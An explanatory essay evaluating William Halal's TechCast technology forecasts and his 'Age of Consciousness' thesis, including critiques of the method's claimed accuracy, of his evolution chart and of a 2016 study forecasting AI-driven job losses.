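# William Halal's Technology's Promise and Beyond Knowledge: technology forecasts and the "Age of Consciousness"

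## Halal, TechCast and the forecasts in Technology's Promise

The American management professor William E. Halal wrote *Technology's Promise* (2008) and *Beyond Knowledge* (2021) about how technology will change society. *Technology's Promise* collects expert forecasts of when new technologies will come into wide use, in fields from energy to space travel. The forecasts come from TechCast, an online project that Halal founded at George Washington University in Washington, DC. In *Beyond Knowledge*, Halal argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over knowledge work, which is mainly handling information, as in analysis, teaching, law or programming. He argues that values, beliefs and purpose will matter more as a result.

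Halal, born in 1933, trained as an aerospace engineer at Purdue University, served in the US Air Force and worked on the Apollo lunar module. He then earned an MBA and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. He joined George Washington University in 1979 and is now professor emeritus there.

TechCast is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see the pooled results and may revise. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s. Answering separately keeps a senior or talkative member from swaying the group, and seeing the pooled results lets an outlier reconsider. Halal ran surveys of this kind well before the TechCast name existed. *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies* (Halal, Kull and Leffmann, 1999) reported four rounds over eight years, covering 85 technologies. *Forecasting the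 technology revolution* (Halal, 2007) called their online successor an improved Delphi method.

### How TechCast arrives at a date

The work starts with nine editors, according to a process diagram in Halal's slides *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change* (2016). They read the technical literature and the press, interview people and attend conferences. For each technology, they write a short analysis of the trends driving it and the trends holding it back. *Forecasts of AI and Future Jobs in 2030* (Halal, Kolber and Davies, 2016) gives political obstacles, high costs and social resistance as examples of trends that hold a technology back. The editors also choose the event to forecast, usually the point at which a technology reaches 30% adoption, because Halal holds that new technologies tend to enter the mainstream at that level.

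The experts then read the analysis online. They were all volunteers, numbering about 100 in 2006 and 150 by the end of 2016. Some were invited and others volunteered themselves, according to *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council. Each expert answers only for familiar fields and enters the most likely year, the eventual size of the market and a level of confidence in the forecast, adding comments where needed. The site pools the answers automatically and updates the published result with every new entry. TechCast collects forecasts continuously, whereas a classic Delphi study ends after a few rounds.

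The AI forecast that Halal presented in May 2016 shows the steps in order. The editors' evidence began with market figures of $1 billion in 1993, $12 billion in 2002, $21 billion in 2007 and $36 billion by 2015. It then covered products such as Siri and IBM's Watson, advances in deep learning and translation, and projects that simulate the brain. It also included two outside forecasts. One was the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that a $1,000 computer would have the power of a human brain by 2020, and the other was that AI would be generally comparable to humans in about 2040. From this evidence, the panel estimated that "weak" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, would replace routine knowledge work about 2025, plus or minus six years, in a market that would level off at about $700 billion.

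No one could have reached that answer from the market figures alone. They imply growth of roughly 32% a year up to 2002, 12% a year to 2007 and 7% a year after that. At 7% a year, a $36 billion market needs more than forty years to reach $700 billion. So the experts were predicting a break in the trend, and their judgment worked better here than extrapolation would have. A weakness of the example is that the highlights Halal chose for the slide include no costs, legal barriers or sources of resistance, although the method calls for them.

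### What the 2008 book contains

Palgrave Macmillan published *Technology's Promise* in June 2008, at 183 pages plus front matter. After an introduction, Halal gives six chapters to forecasts by field: energy and the environment, high-tech manufacturing and globalization, information technology and e-commerce, medicine and biogenetics, transportation, and space. The second part covers social effects, with a chapter on business, government and other institutions, one on a coming "Age of Consciousness", and a closing chapter of scenarios that Halal presents as a trip through time. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit whose website carries a review of the book, also lists an appendix on the expert panel.

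AI and the intelligent interface, TechCast's term for computers that people can talk to, belong with Halal's chapter on information technology, *Society Moves Online* (2008), whose keywords include speech recognition and optical computers. In these years Halal expected working, shopping and learning to move online and machines to handle the conversation. In a later article for the Malaysian outlet myForesight, he described a virtual salesperson that greets customers by name, knows all the merchandise and never loses patience. He also wrote that around 2020 smart robots would enter homes and offices and good AI would automate routine tasks.

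*Technology's Promise* (Halal, 2006), an article in *The Futurist*, gives a dated list of forecasts from the period of the book. It shares the book's title and draws on its drafts. TechCast surveyed its panel again every year or so and the estimates changed, so dates in the article may differ from those in the book. The scores that follow apply to the article.

### The 2006 dates against events

Some of the forecasts failed outright. Halal reported that hypersonic planes, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would probably make 30% of long flights by 2020. As of 2026, no airline flies one, or even a supersonic successor to Concorde. The panel expected a permanent Moon base and a human landing on Mars in about 2025, and neither has happened. It expected hybrid cars to reach 30% adoption between 2012 and 2018, but they made up only about 2% of new-vehicle sales in the United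 States in 2018. It also expected most security systems to rely mainly on biometrics by 2010, give or take two years. Passwords were still dominant in 2012, and Apple first put a fingerprint reader on the iPhone in September 2013.

The energy forecast was also wrong. TechCast expected alternative sources to supply 30% of the world's energy by 2020, plus or minus five years. Fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths of it in the mid-2020s, and more on some ways of counting, leaving at most a fifth for everything else. Halal started from the claim that alternatives made up 17% of energy use and were growing by 30% a year. Those two figures cannot describe the same group of sources. If total demand held steady, a 17% share growing at that rate would exceed total demand within seven years. The 17% must have consisted mostly of slow-growing sources such as hydropower, nuclear power and wood,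 while the 30% fits wind and solar, which then supplied a very small share of the total. Combining the two figures would have led anyone to expect the change too early.

The article forecast that the first "space cruiser" would fly 50 to 100 miles up around 2014, but space tourism arrived later. Virgin Galactic's passenger craft first passed 50 miles in December 2018, and its competitor Blue Origin carried a paying customer in July 2021.

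The forecasts for information technology did much better. Technology's Promise forecast that quantum computers, which use the behavior of matter at the smallest scales to work on certain problems, would become commercially available about 2021, plus or minus five years. The Canadian company D-Wave sold a specialized machine in 2011, and IBM introduced a general-purpose commercial system in 2019, well inside the window. The forecast reasonably counts as correct, though commercial availability is a much easier standard to meet than TechCast's usual 30% adoption. The book also forecast that virtual education would enter the mainstream about 2015. In the autumn of that year, close to 30% of US college students were taking at least one course at a distance. That is almost an exact match when measured by students, though a looser one as a share of all teaching.

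The value of another successful forecast depends on how its wording is read. TechCast estimated that 30% of the world's people would have access to "telephones, TV, Internet, and other forms of IT" by 2016. In his slides of that year, Halal counted 6 billion mobile phones, equal to 76% of the world's population. But the world already had about one mobile subscription for every three people in 2005, so the telephone part of the forecast was close to true when it appeared. If access had to include the Internet, the forecast came true around 2011, five years early. The 2016 slides also include a forecast that is easier to test, that half the world would be on the Internet by 2019, plus or minus two years. This was a good forecast, made about three years ahead. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that keeps these statistics, announced that the world reached the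 halfway mark at the end of 2018.

Several of the most striking predictions are too vague to score. The panel thought that cancer patients would commonly recover and lead full lives by about 2023. About two-thirds of American patients were already surviving five years or more when the article came out, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure. Smart robots were forecast to reach the mainstream, at 30% adoption, about 2020, but it is unclear who had to adopt them and which machines counted. A robot vacuum cleaner might qualify. Halal described robots that walk, climb stairs, converse and help around the house, and ordinary homes did not have these by 2020, so by his description the forecast was wrong.

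The 2020 scenario for AI has the same problem. Computing power was to "match the human brain" and so allow AI to permeate daily life. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, so the same 2020 machine can exceed some of them and fall short of others. The prediction that AI would permeate daily life has held up far better. Speech recognition was routine on phones by 2020, and the general public began using AI in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A reader who planned around Halal's scenario in 2006 would have been a few years early but right about the direction, and most people at the time predicted AI's progress less well.

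TechCast also combined its dates into forecasts for the whole economy. Halal (2013), in *Forecasting the Technology Revolution*, expected a new global upcycle about 2015 and an advanced stage of development about 2020. The myForesight article gives the reasons. Green technology, e-commerce and new kinds of car were all expected around 2015, and US stock markets seemed to follow 35-year cycles. The last cycle does not quite fit, since Halal starts it in 1980 and ends it with the crisis of 2008, only 28 years later. The expected boom did not appear in the later 2010s, when world growth stayed near its earlier pace. In 2020 the pandemic, which no panel of technologists could have dated, shrank the world economy by about 3%.

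### The claimed margin of error

TechCast reports much smaller errors than this record shows. Halal, Kolber and Davies state that validation shows an average error band of about +1/-3 years for forecasts ten years out, citing Halal's 2013 paper. It is unclear what that figure measures. The 2013 paper's abstract mentions no test of accuracy, and earlier accounts explain an error figure that mostly measures something other than accuracy.

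The fullest explanation is in *The Future of the Future*, a column on the TechCast project in the trade magazine KMWorld. It reports that after 15 years of use, forecasts varied by an average of plus or minus three years, with standard deviations averaging 4.3 years. The project had also recorded "arrivals" of several technologies, all roughly within the same three-year margin. The column accurately calls the results replicable within that margin. Halal made the same two points in 2006 and added that they were compelling because the panel's membership had changed in the meantime. The method goes back to the 1999 paper, in which Halal and colleagues compared four survey rounds to estimate what they called the range of variance.

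So the three-year figure mainly measures drift, which is how far the panel's answer moves from one survey to the next. A panel's estimates can drift very little and still be far off. For example, a panel might say in 2000 that a technology will arrive in 2020, then say 2022 in 2004 and 2021 in 2008. These estimates are within two years of each other, but if the technology arrives in 2040, they were all wrong by at least 18 years.

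Averaging makes such stability easy to get. If the 4.3 years is the spread of individual answers, and about 50 experts respond, then the average has a standard error of 4.3 divided by the square root of 50, or about seven months. A new panel of similar people would produce an average close to the old one, whether or not either was right. KMWorld's column acknowledges that a consensus can be wrong but says the experts' biases usually cancel out. Biases cancel only when they point in different directions. A panel of technology enthusiasts may well share a bias toward early dates, and the misses in the 2006 list are in that direction: planes, hybrids, biometrics, energy, Mars and space tourism all came later than forecast or have yet to come.

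The recorded arrivals are evidence of accuracy, but there are only "several" of them, and TechCast followed about 70 technologies. Averaging the errors for arrivals also creates a selection problem, because it leaves out technologies that have not arrived, such as hypersonic airliners, however late they are. A proper test would score every forecast from a given year once the dates had passed, counting each missing technology as late by at least the time elapsed since its forecast date. Unless the 2013 band rests on such a test, +1/-3 is best read as an estimate of how consistent the panel is, accompanied by a handful of favorable cases.

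Halal also claims that the process reduces uncertainty to about 20% or 30%. The 2016 slides count the status quo as 100% uncertainty, subtract 30 to 40 points for the background data and another 30 to 40 for the expert survey, and end with about 30%. Halal says the figure comes from experience. It has no unit that anyone could check, and it is about as informative as one participant's remark that the forecasts get decision makers "into the right ballpark".

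### What the National Academies found

Halal and his hosts have often cited the National Academies in TechCast's favor. According to a speaker notice in the Policy Studies Organization's *Dupont Summit 2012* (2012), the Academies cited it as one of the top three systems available, and in the myForesight article Halal strengthened this to one of the three best in the world. The Academies' report contains no such ranking. Its committee wanted to compare existing systems with the features it had drawn up for an ideal one. It picked three that covered many technologies, consulted many experts and would give the committee access to a senior member of staff. It included X2 because the study's sponsor asked for it, and chose TechCast and the British government's Delta Scan in order to look at different approaches.

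The National Research Council's committee gave TechCast an overall grade of "partially meets", the same as the other two. It liked TechCast's simplicity, low running cost, clear output and international panel, about half of which came from outside the United States. It also credited TechCast with quantifying timing, market size and confidence, whereas X2's output was largely qualitative. It criticized the administrators for choosing the topics themselves and not disclosing how they screened or analyzed them. It found the criteria for joining the panel unclear, though the panel's makeup strongly affects the results, and it found no apparent procedure for reducing bias. It also noted that TechCast did not publish specific signs that users could track to see whether a forecast was on course. The committee described the product as "a single view of the future synthesized by the system operator".

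These points all concern design. The committee did not compare any of TechCast's past forecasts with what happened, so its report cannot support the claimed error band. The committee did conclude that any of the three systems could be the foundation for a more robust one.

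## Why Halal expects an Age of Consciousness

Halal raised the Age of Consciousness as a question in chapter 9 of *Technology's Promise* (2008), titled *An Age of Consciousness: The Next Place in Technology's Promise?* There he describes a flight home from Korea on which a Baptist pastor in the same row asked "Are you saved?" He writes that the conversation confronted him with the enormous question of consciousness. By 2021 he had made the Age of Consciousness the thesis of a book, *Beyond Knowledge: How Technology Is Driving an Age of Consciousness*, in which he argues that the new age has begun.

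In a 2022 interview with The Visioneers, a network that gives awards to people it considers visionary leaders, Halal described what changed his mind. He had once told the futurist Willis Harman about his plan for democratic corporations, and Harman answered that it would mean nothing without a change in consciousness. Later, while running TechCast, Halal noticed that people who denied climate change were ignoring plain facts because they preferred to. He took this as the start of something new.

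### The argument in four steps

Halal argues that knowledge is now abundant because a smartphone puts most of it within anyone's reach. AI is also automating knowledge work, which he says threatens roughly half of all jobs. In *On Point*, an interview for AFCEA, a US association of military communications specialists, he says that whatever lies beyond knowledge is "by definition" consciousness. He therefore expects people's attention, and in time their work and institutions, to move to consciousness.

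In an essay for the *Journal of Futures Studies*, Halal (2026) defines consciousness as the behavior and content of the mind, and divides it into two parts. The objective part consists of perception, data and knowledge, which suit machines. The subjective part consists of emotions, beliefs, purpose and free will. He calls the subjective part "higher consciousness", or just "consciousness". Philosophers usually use the word for subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. They treat perception as a central case of consciousness, but Halal assigns it to machines. His argument therefore does not depend on whether an AI can have experiences. He also does not use the word as praise, since he counts hatred and delusion as part of consciousness.

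This definition ensures that something is left over once machines do the knowledge work, but not that society will organize itself around it. When machines took over most farm work, people moved to factories and offices because employers there were hiring, and nobody could have deduced that from a definition of farming. Halal needs evidence that demand for values, purpose and imagination will grow as AI spreads, and that AI will not supply much of these too.

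Halal's second cause, social media, explains the present better. Social media let anyone broadcast anything, and the number of claims forces people to choose what to believe by what they like or how they feel. Halal dates the new age from about 2020. AI had taken over little knowledge work by then, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so automation cannot have caused the change. If Halal is right about the date, social media was the main cause, and automation can at most strengthen the effect later.

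In *The Noosphere Is Here*, a Kosmos article drawn from the book, Halal connects these networks with an older idea, the Jesuit scientist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's "noosphere", a web of consciousness around the Earth. Halal says it now exists, and counts two billion personal computers, 14 billion cell phones and laptops, and two billion televisions. These figures show that people are connected but not that they think together, and Halal himself complains about the nonsense the network carries.

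Halal told the American radio program Coast to Coast AM (2022) that, according to his organization's research, 60% of people's decisions rest on emotions, values and beliefs. Showing that a new age has begun would require an earlier figure for comparison, because the share could also have been 60% in 1950.

### The "beyond knowledge test"

Halal argues that more information will not solve a problem that persists because of values, beliefs, self-interest or other subjective matters. The solution to such a problem lies "beyond knowledge". One of his examples in the Kosmos article is gun control. Researchers have studied it thoroughly and Congress has more information than it can handle, yet the deadlock continues. Halal blames conflicting values, reluctance to compromise and hunger for power, and concludes that people must change their consciousness to end it.

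The test is good at picking out disputes that another study will not settle, but Halal's remedy does not follow from it. He says strong majorities already support action on guns. In April 2013, 54 of the 100 US senators voted to extend background checks on gun buyers, and the measure failed because it needed 60. It would have passed the Senate under a simple-majority rule without any change in anyone's beliefs.

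Climate change, another of Halal's examples, shows that new knowledge can sometimes help with a problem even when people's values conflict. In the 2026 essay, he cites the scientist Hannah Ritchie, who finds that energy efficiency, solar power and wind power are bringing global carbon emissions to their peak. A buyer who cares nothing about the climate may still choose solar panels because they are cheap.

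### The Life Cycle of Evolution

Halal's claim that consciousness is the next stage of evolution, and that it is starting now, depends on a graph he calls the Life Cycle of Evolution. The vertical axis shows seven stages, from the beginnings of life to the Age of Consciousness, and the horizontal axis shows time. The stages cover about 3.5 billion years, which would need a graph 35 kilometers wide at one millimeter per century. Halal therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which each unit of distance represents a tenfold change in the number of years.

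Halal notes that on an ordinary scale the line would run flat and then turn straight up. On the logarithmic scale he sees an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises fast and then levels off, like the growth of a bacterial culture or a child. He concludes that civilization also has a life cycle and is now reaching maturity.

The curve's shape depends partly on an arbitrary choice of reference date. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so a chart of the past has to count years back from some date after the last event. The Visioneers report that Halal counts from the year 2500. The industrial age began 650 years before that date and the Age of Consciousness 480 years before it. The four latest stages all begin within about 2% of the width given to the past, almost in a vertical line. If each stage counts as one step up, the curve is steepest in 2020, and all of the leveling off lies in the empty space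 between now and 2500. Counting from 2030 instead would turn the near-vertical climb since 1850 into a fairly steady slope.

The vertical axis is also a problem because it shows a list of stages rather than a measured quantity. Halal marks three turning points on the curve: a take-off when the great religions spread, between 500 BCE and 600 CE; a pivot about 1975, when he says population growth peaked (the growth rate actually peaked in the 1960s); and the start of maturity about 2020. He takes these points from religion, demography and recent American politics, so they don't track changes in any single thing.

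Halal also uses the lengths of the stages to date the next one. The Kosmos article gives five lengths, each shorter than the one before.

| Time taken to reach | Years | Shorter than the previous stage by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Agrarian civilization | about 4,000,000 | – |
| Industrial society | 9,000 | 444 |
| Post-industrial era | 100 | 90 |
| Knowledge Age | 50 | 2 |
| Age of Consciousness | 20 | 2.5 |

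The stages do not shorten by a constant factor, so the date of the next one depends on which factor the forecaster picks. The Knowledge Age began in 2000, after the 50-year Service Age. Dividing 50 by 2 puts the next stage in 2025, while dividing it by 90 puts it in the summer of 2000. The factor of 2.5 can't be used to project the date, because it comes from a 20-year period that already assumes when the next stage begins. In the 2026 essay, Halal expects the next stage 20 to 30 years after 2000, based on a single ratio between the 100 years of the Industrial Age and the 50 years of the Service Age.

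The projection also conflicts with the S-curve. If the stages kept halving, the next ones would take 12.5 years, then about six, then about three, and infinitely many new ages would begin before 2050. Halal avoids this result by saying that the curve is leveling off, but new stages come more slowly on such a curve. He assumes that change keeps accelerating when he dates the Age of Consciousness, then assumes that it slows down to make that age the final stage, and the data do not show when the slowdown begins.

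### What critics found in similar charts

Other writers have disputed charts of this kind for two decades. Kurzweil used one to argue that technological change is heading for a "singularity" about 2045, when it would become too fast for people to follow. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily, which would mean the choice of milestones produced the curve. In his defense, Kurzweil said that 15 separate lists of milestones gave the same trend.

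The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected most of those lists, explained in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) why they were not independent. One list came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists in his collection had heavily influenced both, and Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of 13 earlier ones. Most lists also came from specialists who covered only their own period, which gave the milestones uneven weight.

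Even an agreed list of milestones can fit more than one curve. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the same 28 milestones. Both fitted the past about equally well, except that the exponential was too high at the latest point. The exponential implied five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but Modis counted none. The S-curve put the next milestone at about 2033 and the one after that at about 2078. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than the S-curve had put it. Using a revised set of milestones, Modis moved the following one from about 2078 to about 2051.

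The same criticism applies more strongly to Halal's graph, though none of this work discusses it. Halal chose his seven stages himself, whereas Modis drew 28 milestones from many lists. Halal counts the 9,000 years of farming as one stage and divides the years since 1850 into four. A historian who also counted writing, iron and printing would find a much gentler acceleration. A different choice of stages can even make each one shorter than the last by a constant factor, which Halal's stages are not. *Expansion and Integration Phases in the Major Stages of Big History* puts the start of life about 5 billion years ago, of human evolution about 5 million and of civilization about 5,000, so each stage is about a thousandth as long as the last and, at that rate, the stage after civilization would last five years.

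### From "post-factual" politics to a mature world

Without the graph, Halal's case depends on what is happening now, and he makes two claims that need different evidence. He says that emotions and beliefs already outweigh facts in public life, and he deplores most of the results. He also hopes that a mature global consciousness will follow. *Technology and the Impact on Communication and Human Consciousness* (EIN Presswire, 2021), which publicized *Beyond Knowledge*, acknowledges the gap between the present and that hope by announcing that the new age "is here, though one may not like its current form".

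As evidence that the age has begun, Halal points to the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and says that half the nation believed the "big lie" of a stolen election. Polls that year put the share nearer a third, which still supports the view that many voters hold on to beliefs against strong evidence. But a new age requires a change over time, and Halal's own examples, which include the Joseph McCarthy witch hunt, Prohibition and the wars that followed the printing press, make one hard to see. He says that mass delusions used to be rare and are now always present, but he does not count them. In the Kosmos article he also reports that fewer than 40% of Americans accept evolution, citing an article from 2006. By 2019 the share had risen to just over half, so acceptance of evolution grew during the years when Halal thinks facts were losing influence.

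Halal hopes for a global consciousness, in which people would see the world as one fragile system and feel loyal to it, as they do to a city or nation. He compares it to the awe astronauts report when they see the Earth from space. In his "One World", nations and corporations would keep their autonomy and work together on shared problems, with support from bodies like the United Nations. He does not expect a world government.

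Halal connects the troubled present to this future by comparing humanity to a teenager. Teenagers have adult bodies but little self-control, and they grow up when the trouble they cause themselves becomes too painful. For humanity, the pain comes from the Global MegaCrisis, his name for the combined threats of climate change, pandemics, inequality and political gridlock. He thinks it will force the world to grow up or perish.

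Halal's comparison of humanity to a teenager describes the problem well, since humanity's technical power has outgrown its ability to control it, but it is much weaker as a forecast. We expect teenagers to mature because billions have done so before them, on a biological schedule and with adults to guide them. Humanity has no such schedule and no older civilization to learn from. A teenager also makes decisions alone, while humanity has to coordinate many governments. Even if every government wanted lower emissions, each would still gain by leaving the cuts to others. Halal's other example, the bacterial culture, suggests a worse outcome, because bacteria in a closed flask stop multiplying when they run out of food and poison themselves with waste, and most of them then die.

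Halal replies that such transitions always look hopeless to those living through them. He writes that childbirth would terrify an onlooker who had never heard of it, although it is normal and usually ends well. He is right that despair is poor evidence of failure. But a fatal illness also looks hopeless to the person who has it, and we can tell it from childbirth only because we have seen many cases of both. Halal guesses that most intelligent species elsewhere in the universe have come through this stage, because life is tenacious, but we know of no such species to check. He also lists disasters that civilization has survived, from the fall of Rome to the Cold War. Only survivors can draw up such a list, so it is weak evidence about the odds of survival. He does accept that nuclear war or environmental collapse could cut the process short.

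He also defends his forecast by citing his record. He says that when computers still filled whole rooms, he told people that personal computers were coming, and they asked why anyone would want one. The publication he cites for this dates from 1993, when more than a fifth of American households already owned a computer. He may well have made the prediction much earlier, but one success with a technology would be little evidence that he can forecast humanity's moral outlook.

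### What Halal would change

Halal believes that institutions shape how people think, and he does not think people should simply wait for global consciousness. The chapter list in The Visioneers' *Beyond Knowledge* covers the institutions of business, government, education and religion, followed by managing one's own mind.

Business matters most to Halal because he considers corporations the world's most powerful institutions. In a "democratic enterprise", managers would work with employees, customers, suppliers and the public to solve problems and would share the gains with them. Halal told The Visioneers that companies could encourage these groups to buy shares, which would make firms less dependent on Wall Street. He also expects less need for regulation because the people a company affects would have a say in running it, and he hopes this will appeal to conservatives.

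As evidence that the change has begun, Halal cites a 2019 statement in which 181 American chief executives promised to serve all stakeholders. He also says that 90% of corporations now practice a "quasi-democratic" form of governance. His reference for that figure is an article whose title gives 90% as the share of companies developing a strategy on environmental, social and governance issues, which a company can do without giving its workers or customers a vote.

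In the book, Halal calls for centrist politics, a larger role for markets, and a global carbon tax, which he thinks could satisfy both left and right. He wants education to shift its focus from teaching to learning, though he admits this is not yet happening to a serious degree. He would move religion's emphasis from doctrine to "spirit", by which he means a person's mood and awareness, not anything supernatural. He groups prayer and meditation with morning coffee as "technologies of consciousness", tools people use to manage their state of mind.

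Readers can judge these ideas separately from the forecast. A carbon tax would cut emissions whether or not civilization has a life cycle, and Germany has long had worker representatives on company boards.

### The dates for global consciousness

Halal has given several dates for the change he hopes for. In the Kosmos article he expected a "Mental/Spiritual Revolution" about 2025. In 2022 he told The Visioneers that global consciousness had about a 50% chance of arriving around 2030, plus or minus five years. *From Doom & Gloom to Optimism & Hope* (Halal, 2023) raised this to 55%. NetGalley's *One World?* (2026), a reviewers' listing for his next book, which came out on August 4, 2026, gives a 65% probability around 2033, again plus or minus five years. Between 2022 and 2026 the expected date moved three years later and the probability rose by 15 percentage points. Halal's 2026 essay explains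 neither change.

The 200-page book covers many of the same topics as *Beyond Knowledge*. The publisher's page, Amplify Publishing Group's *William E. Halal*, advertises material on the technology revolution, science and spirit, democracy in business, and changes in government, education and religion.

Halal says that a revolution in thought starts each stage of history, so the Mental/Spiritual Revolution of 2025 should be the cause and the global consciousness of 2033 the result. But he hardly separates them, and describes both as a collective epiphany, a new mindset or a code of global ethics. The timing is also odd, because a revolution due about 2025 is supposed to "kick-start" an age that he says began in 2020. By January 2026 he was writing that the revolution was under way, but he didn't name an event that marked its start.

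Halal says that TechCast's experts gave the 65% estimate after reviewing his background data "and more", but he does not say how many took part, how far they disagreed or exactly what they were asked. The 2023 article gives more detail about a related forecast, a "Global Crisis Break" in which most people in the world turn from pessimism to optimism. Fifteen experts gave it a 66% probability and dated it to about 2027. Halal thought the sample small but good enough for a rough answer. Two of the experts he quotes doubted that such a break was near, and Halal answered that such skeptics showed a "failure of nerve". Because he organizes the panels, this public criticism makes it harder for the next one to disagree.

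The 2023 article supported its forecast with a hopeful scenario for the next few years, and only some of its predictions came true. Halal correctly expected criminal charges against Donald Trump and a takeoff of AI about 2025. But he also announced "Peak Trump", and Trump won the presidency again in 2024. He expected a global boom about 2025, but world growth stayed close to 3%. Halal's earlier survey with the futurist Michael Marien was much gloomier. By his own account, it found a 60–70% probability of disaster from the same kinds of threat. *Facing the Global Megacrisis* (Halal and Marien, 2011) ended with a guardedly optimistic analysis and a decidedly pessimistic one. The two estimates do not strictly contradict each other, because a disaster could still come before global consciousness, but a reader would want to know how Halal combines them.

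The Crisis Break would be easier to check than global consciousness, since pollsters can ask people whether they are optimistic. Halal expects global consciousness to grow with each crisis until it becomes the "dominant worldview", but he says nobody really knows what it will look like. Loosely defined, it may have arrived already. In a 2016 GlobeScan poll for the BBC World Service, 51% of respondents across 18 countries saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. Halal's global carbon tax would be a stricter test, because nations would have to accept a real cost for a shared benefit. If all the largest emitters were charging one by 2038, when his forecast window closes, he would have a strong case.

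## Values and judgment when AI does knowledge work

Halal's forecast of an Age of Consciousness depends on people keeping some abilities that AI cannot supply. In a 2016 study of future jobs, Halal, Jonathan Kolber and Owen Davies wrote that AI may solve hard problems but cannot provide "vision, purpose, imagination, values, wisdom" or the other capabilities that leaders need for difficult choices. Halal expects automation to make these abilities more valuable.

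The economic reasoning is sound but incomplete. When a machine makes one part of a job cheaper, employers may want more of the work that complements it. A company whose AI drafts ten business plans in an hour needs someone to choose among them. But if AI can also choose well, the company may not need that person, so Halal's conclusion depends on the limits of AI's abilities.

### The "Structure of Consciousness"

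Halal's answer is a figure that ranks the parts of the mind, from the body at the bottom through brain, mind and subjectivity to spirit at the top. Beside these levels, it lists functions in rising order: perception, awareness, memory, emotion, will and choice, purpose, beliefs and values, imagination, parapsychology, peak experiences and vision. Another column, which includes a question mark, shows AI's reach. His text puts purpose and most of the functions above it beyond AI's reach. In his 2026 essay, he leaves emotion and free will to people as well.

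Parapsychology is a strange entry, because nobody has reliably demonstrated psychic powers. A bigger problem is that the ranking suggests AI must acquire these functions in order, as if each needed the ones below it. In people these abilities come together, but machines have acquired them unevenly. Computers had excellent memories decades before they could recognize a cat, though the figure puts perception below memory. A machine might also produce imaginative work without any awareness, so a function's place in the ranking is a poor guide to whether AI can perform it.

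### The 2016 study of jobs in 2030

The jobs study covered the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Halal and colleagues sorted work by how easily machines could take it over. Complex manual work includes cooking, cleaning and carpentry. Routine work includes truck driving and most factory and clerical jobs. Service and knowledge work covers teaching, law, medicine and management, and creative work covers leadership, innovation and starting companies. They also counted people living on a guaranteed minimum income separately from the ordinary unemployed. This income is a government payment that could go to everyone or only to the poor.

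TechCast's experts read this background, an optimistic essay by Halal and a pessimistic one by Kolber and Davies. They then estimated how the labor force would divide among the categories in 2030. Of about 150 experts, 53 completed the survey.

| Category | Starting share (2012) | Average estimate for 2030 | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex manual work | 19% | 18% | 5 |
| Routine work | 35% | 17% | 8 |
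| Service and knowledge work | 34% | 31% | 9 |
| Creative work | 4% | 15% | 12 |
| Guaranteed minimum income | 0% | 8% | 11 |
| Unemployed | 8% | 11% | 6 |

The authors call this outcome "muddling through", in which new creative jobs and minimum-income payments keep unemployment tolerable. They describe the net job losses as relatively few, but in their table the four kinds of work fall from 92% of the labor force at the start to 81% in 2030, a loss of about one job in eight. Creative work replaces only half of the 22 percentage points lost in the other three kinds. Unemployment rises by just three points because another eight points of the labor force move onto the minimum income. If those people were counted as unemployed, the rate would be 19%.

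The averages also hide wide disagreement among the experts. For the minimum income, the standard deviation is larger than the average. Since no share can fall below zero, many experts must have expected little or nothing while a few expected a great deal. The study attributes the middle path to a majority of the panel, but averages like these can describe a future that few of the experts predicted.

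Some of the predicted growth in creative work may come from how jobs were classified. The background material classed management and the arts as service and knowledge work, but the results list managers and artists under creative work. An expert who moved managers from one category to the other would seem to predict a boom in creative work without expecting anyone to change jobs. The experts had also just read TechCast's earlier forecast of 10% unemployment, so their estimate of 11% is not an independent check on it.

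The survey also asked which policies would reduce unemployment. Better education and training came first, with 56%, followed by help for entrepreneurs and innovators, with 45%. The ranked options did not include a minimum income, although the panel's forecast relied on one.

### The growth case and the crisis case

Halal was more hopeful than his panel. In his essay, he argued that people have feared mass unemployment throughout industrialization but have seldom seen it, because automation lowers costs and frees workers for jobs nobody had foreseen. He thought service and knowledge work could grow to 50–60% of all jobs by 2030, compared with the panel's 31%. In a scenario at the end of the study, he wrote that the gain in creative work could reach 20–30%. If complex manual work stayed near a fifth of the labor force, even the low ends of these ranges would leave only about a tenth for routine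 work and unemployment together. Halal gave this kind of boom a 20–30% chance.

Kolber and Davies expected employment to fall by at least 20%. They argued that employers care about results, so a company that needs a diagnosis, a news story or a calm reply to an angry customer can use a machine that feels nothing if the work is good enough. Narrow systems that each do one job well could therefore replace many workers without matching a whole human mind. They also doubted that creative work would absorb those workers. Few people have outstanding creative talent, they wrote, and machines would master most new occupations before people could retrain.

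Kolber and Davies had the better argument about what AI needs to do to replace someone. Halal's appeal to history is weaker than it seems because earlier machines left most of the thinking to people, and displaced workers could move into jobs that required it. But the argument for a crisis does little to establish how quickly AI would replace workers. Even after a machine is good enough, an employer has to trust it, reorganize the work around it and answer for its mistakes, which can take years.

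### The employment forecasts against events

TechCast forecast that unemployment in OECD countries would reach 10% by 2021, plus or minus three years, and its experts were 61% confident. The forecast was wrong, since the OECD-wide rate stayed below 10% even at the pandemic peak in the spring of 2020. The OECD (2024) reported a rate of 4.9% for October 2024, close to the end of the forecast window, and a rate at or just below 5.0% since March 2022. The latest figure from the OECD (2026) is 5.0% for September 2026, against a record low of 4.8% in June 2023. In the study's background data, the average had already fallen from 8.3% in 2010 to 7.3% in 2014, so the experts were predicting a reversal, which did not happen. Unemployment would now have to more than double in about four years to reach the experts' 11%.

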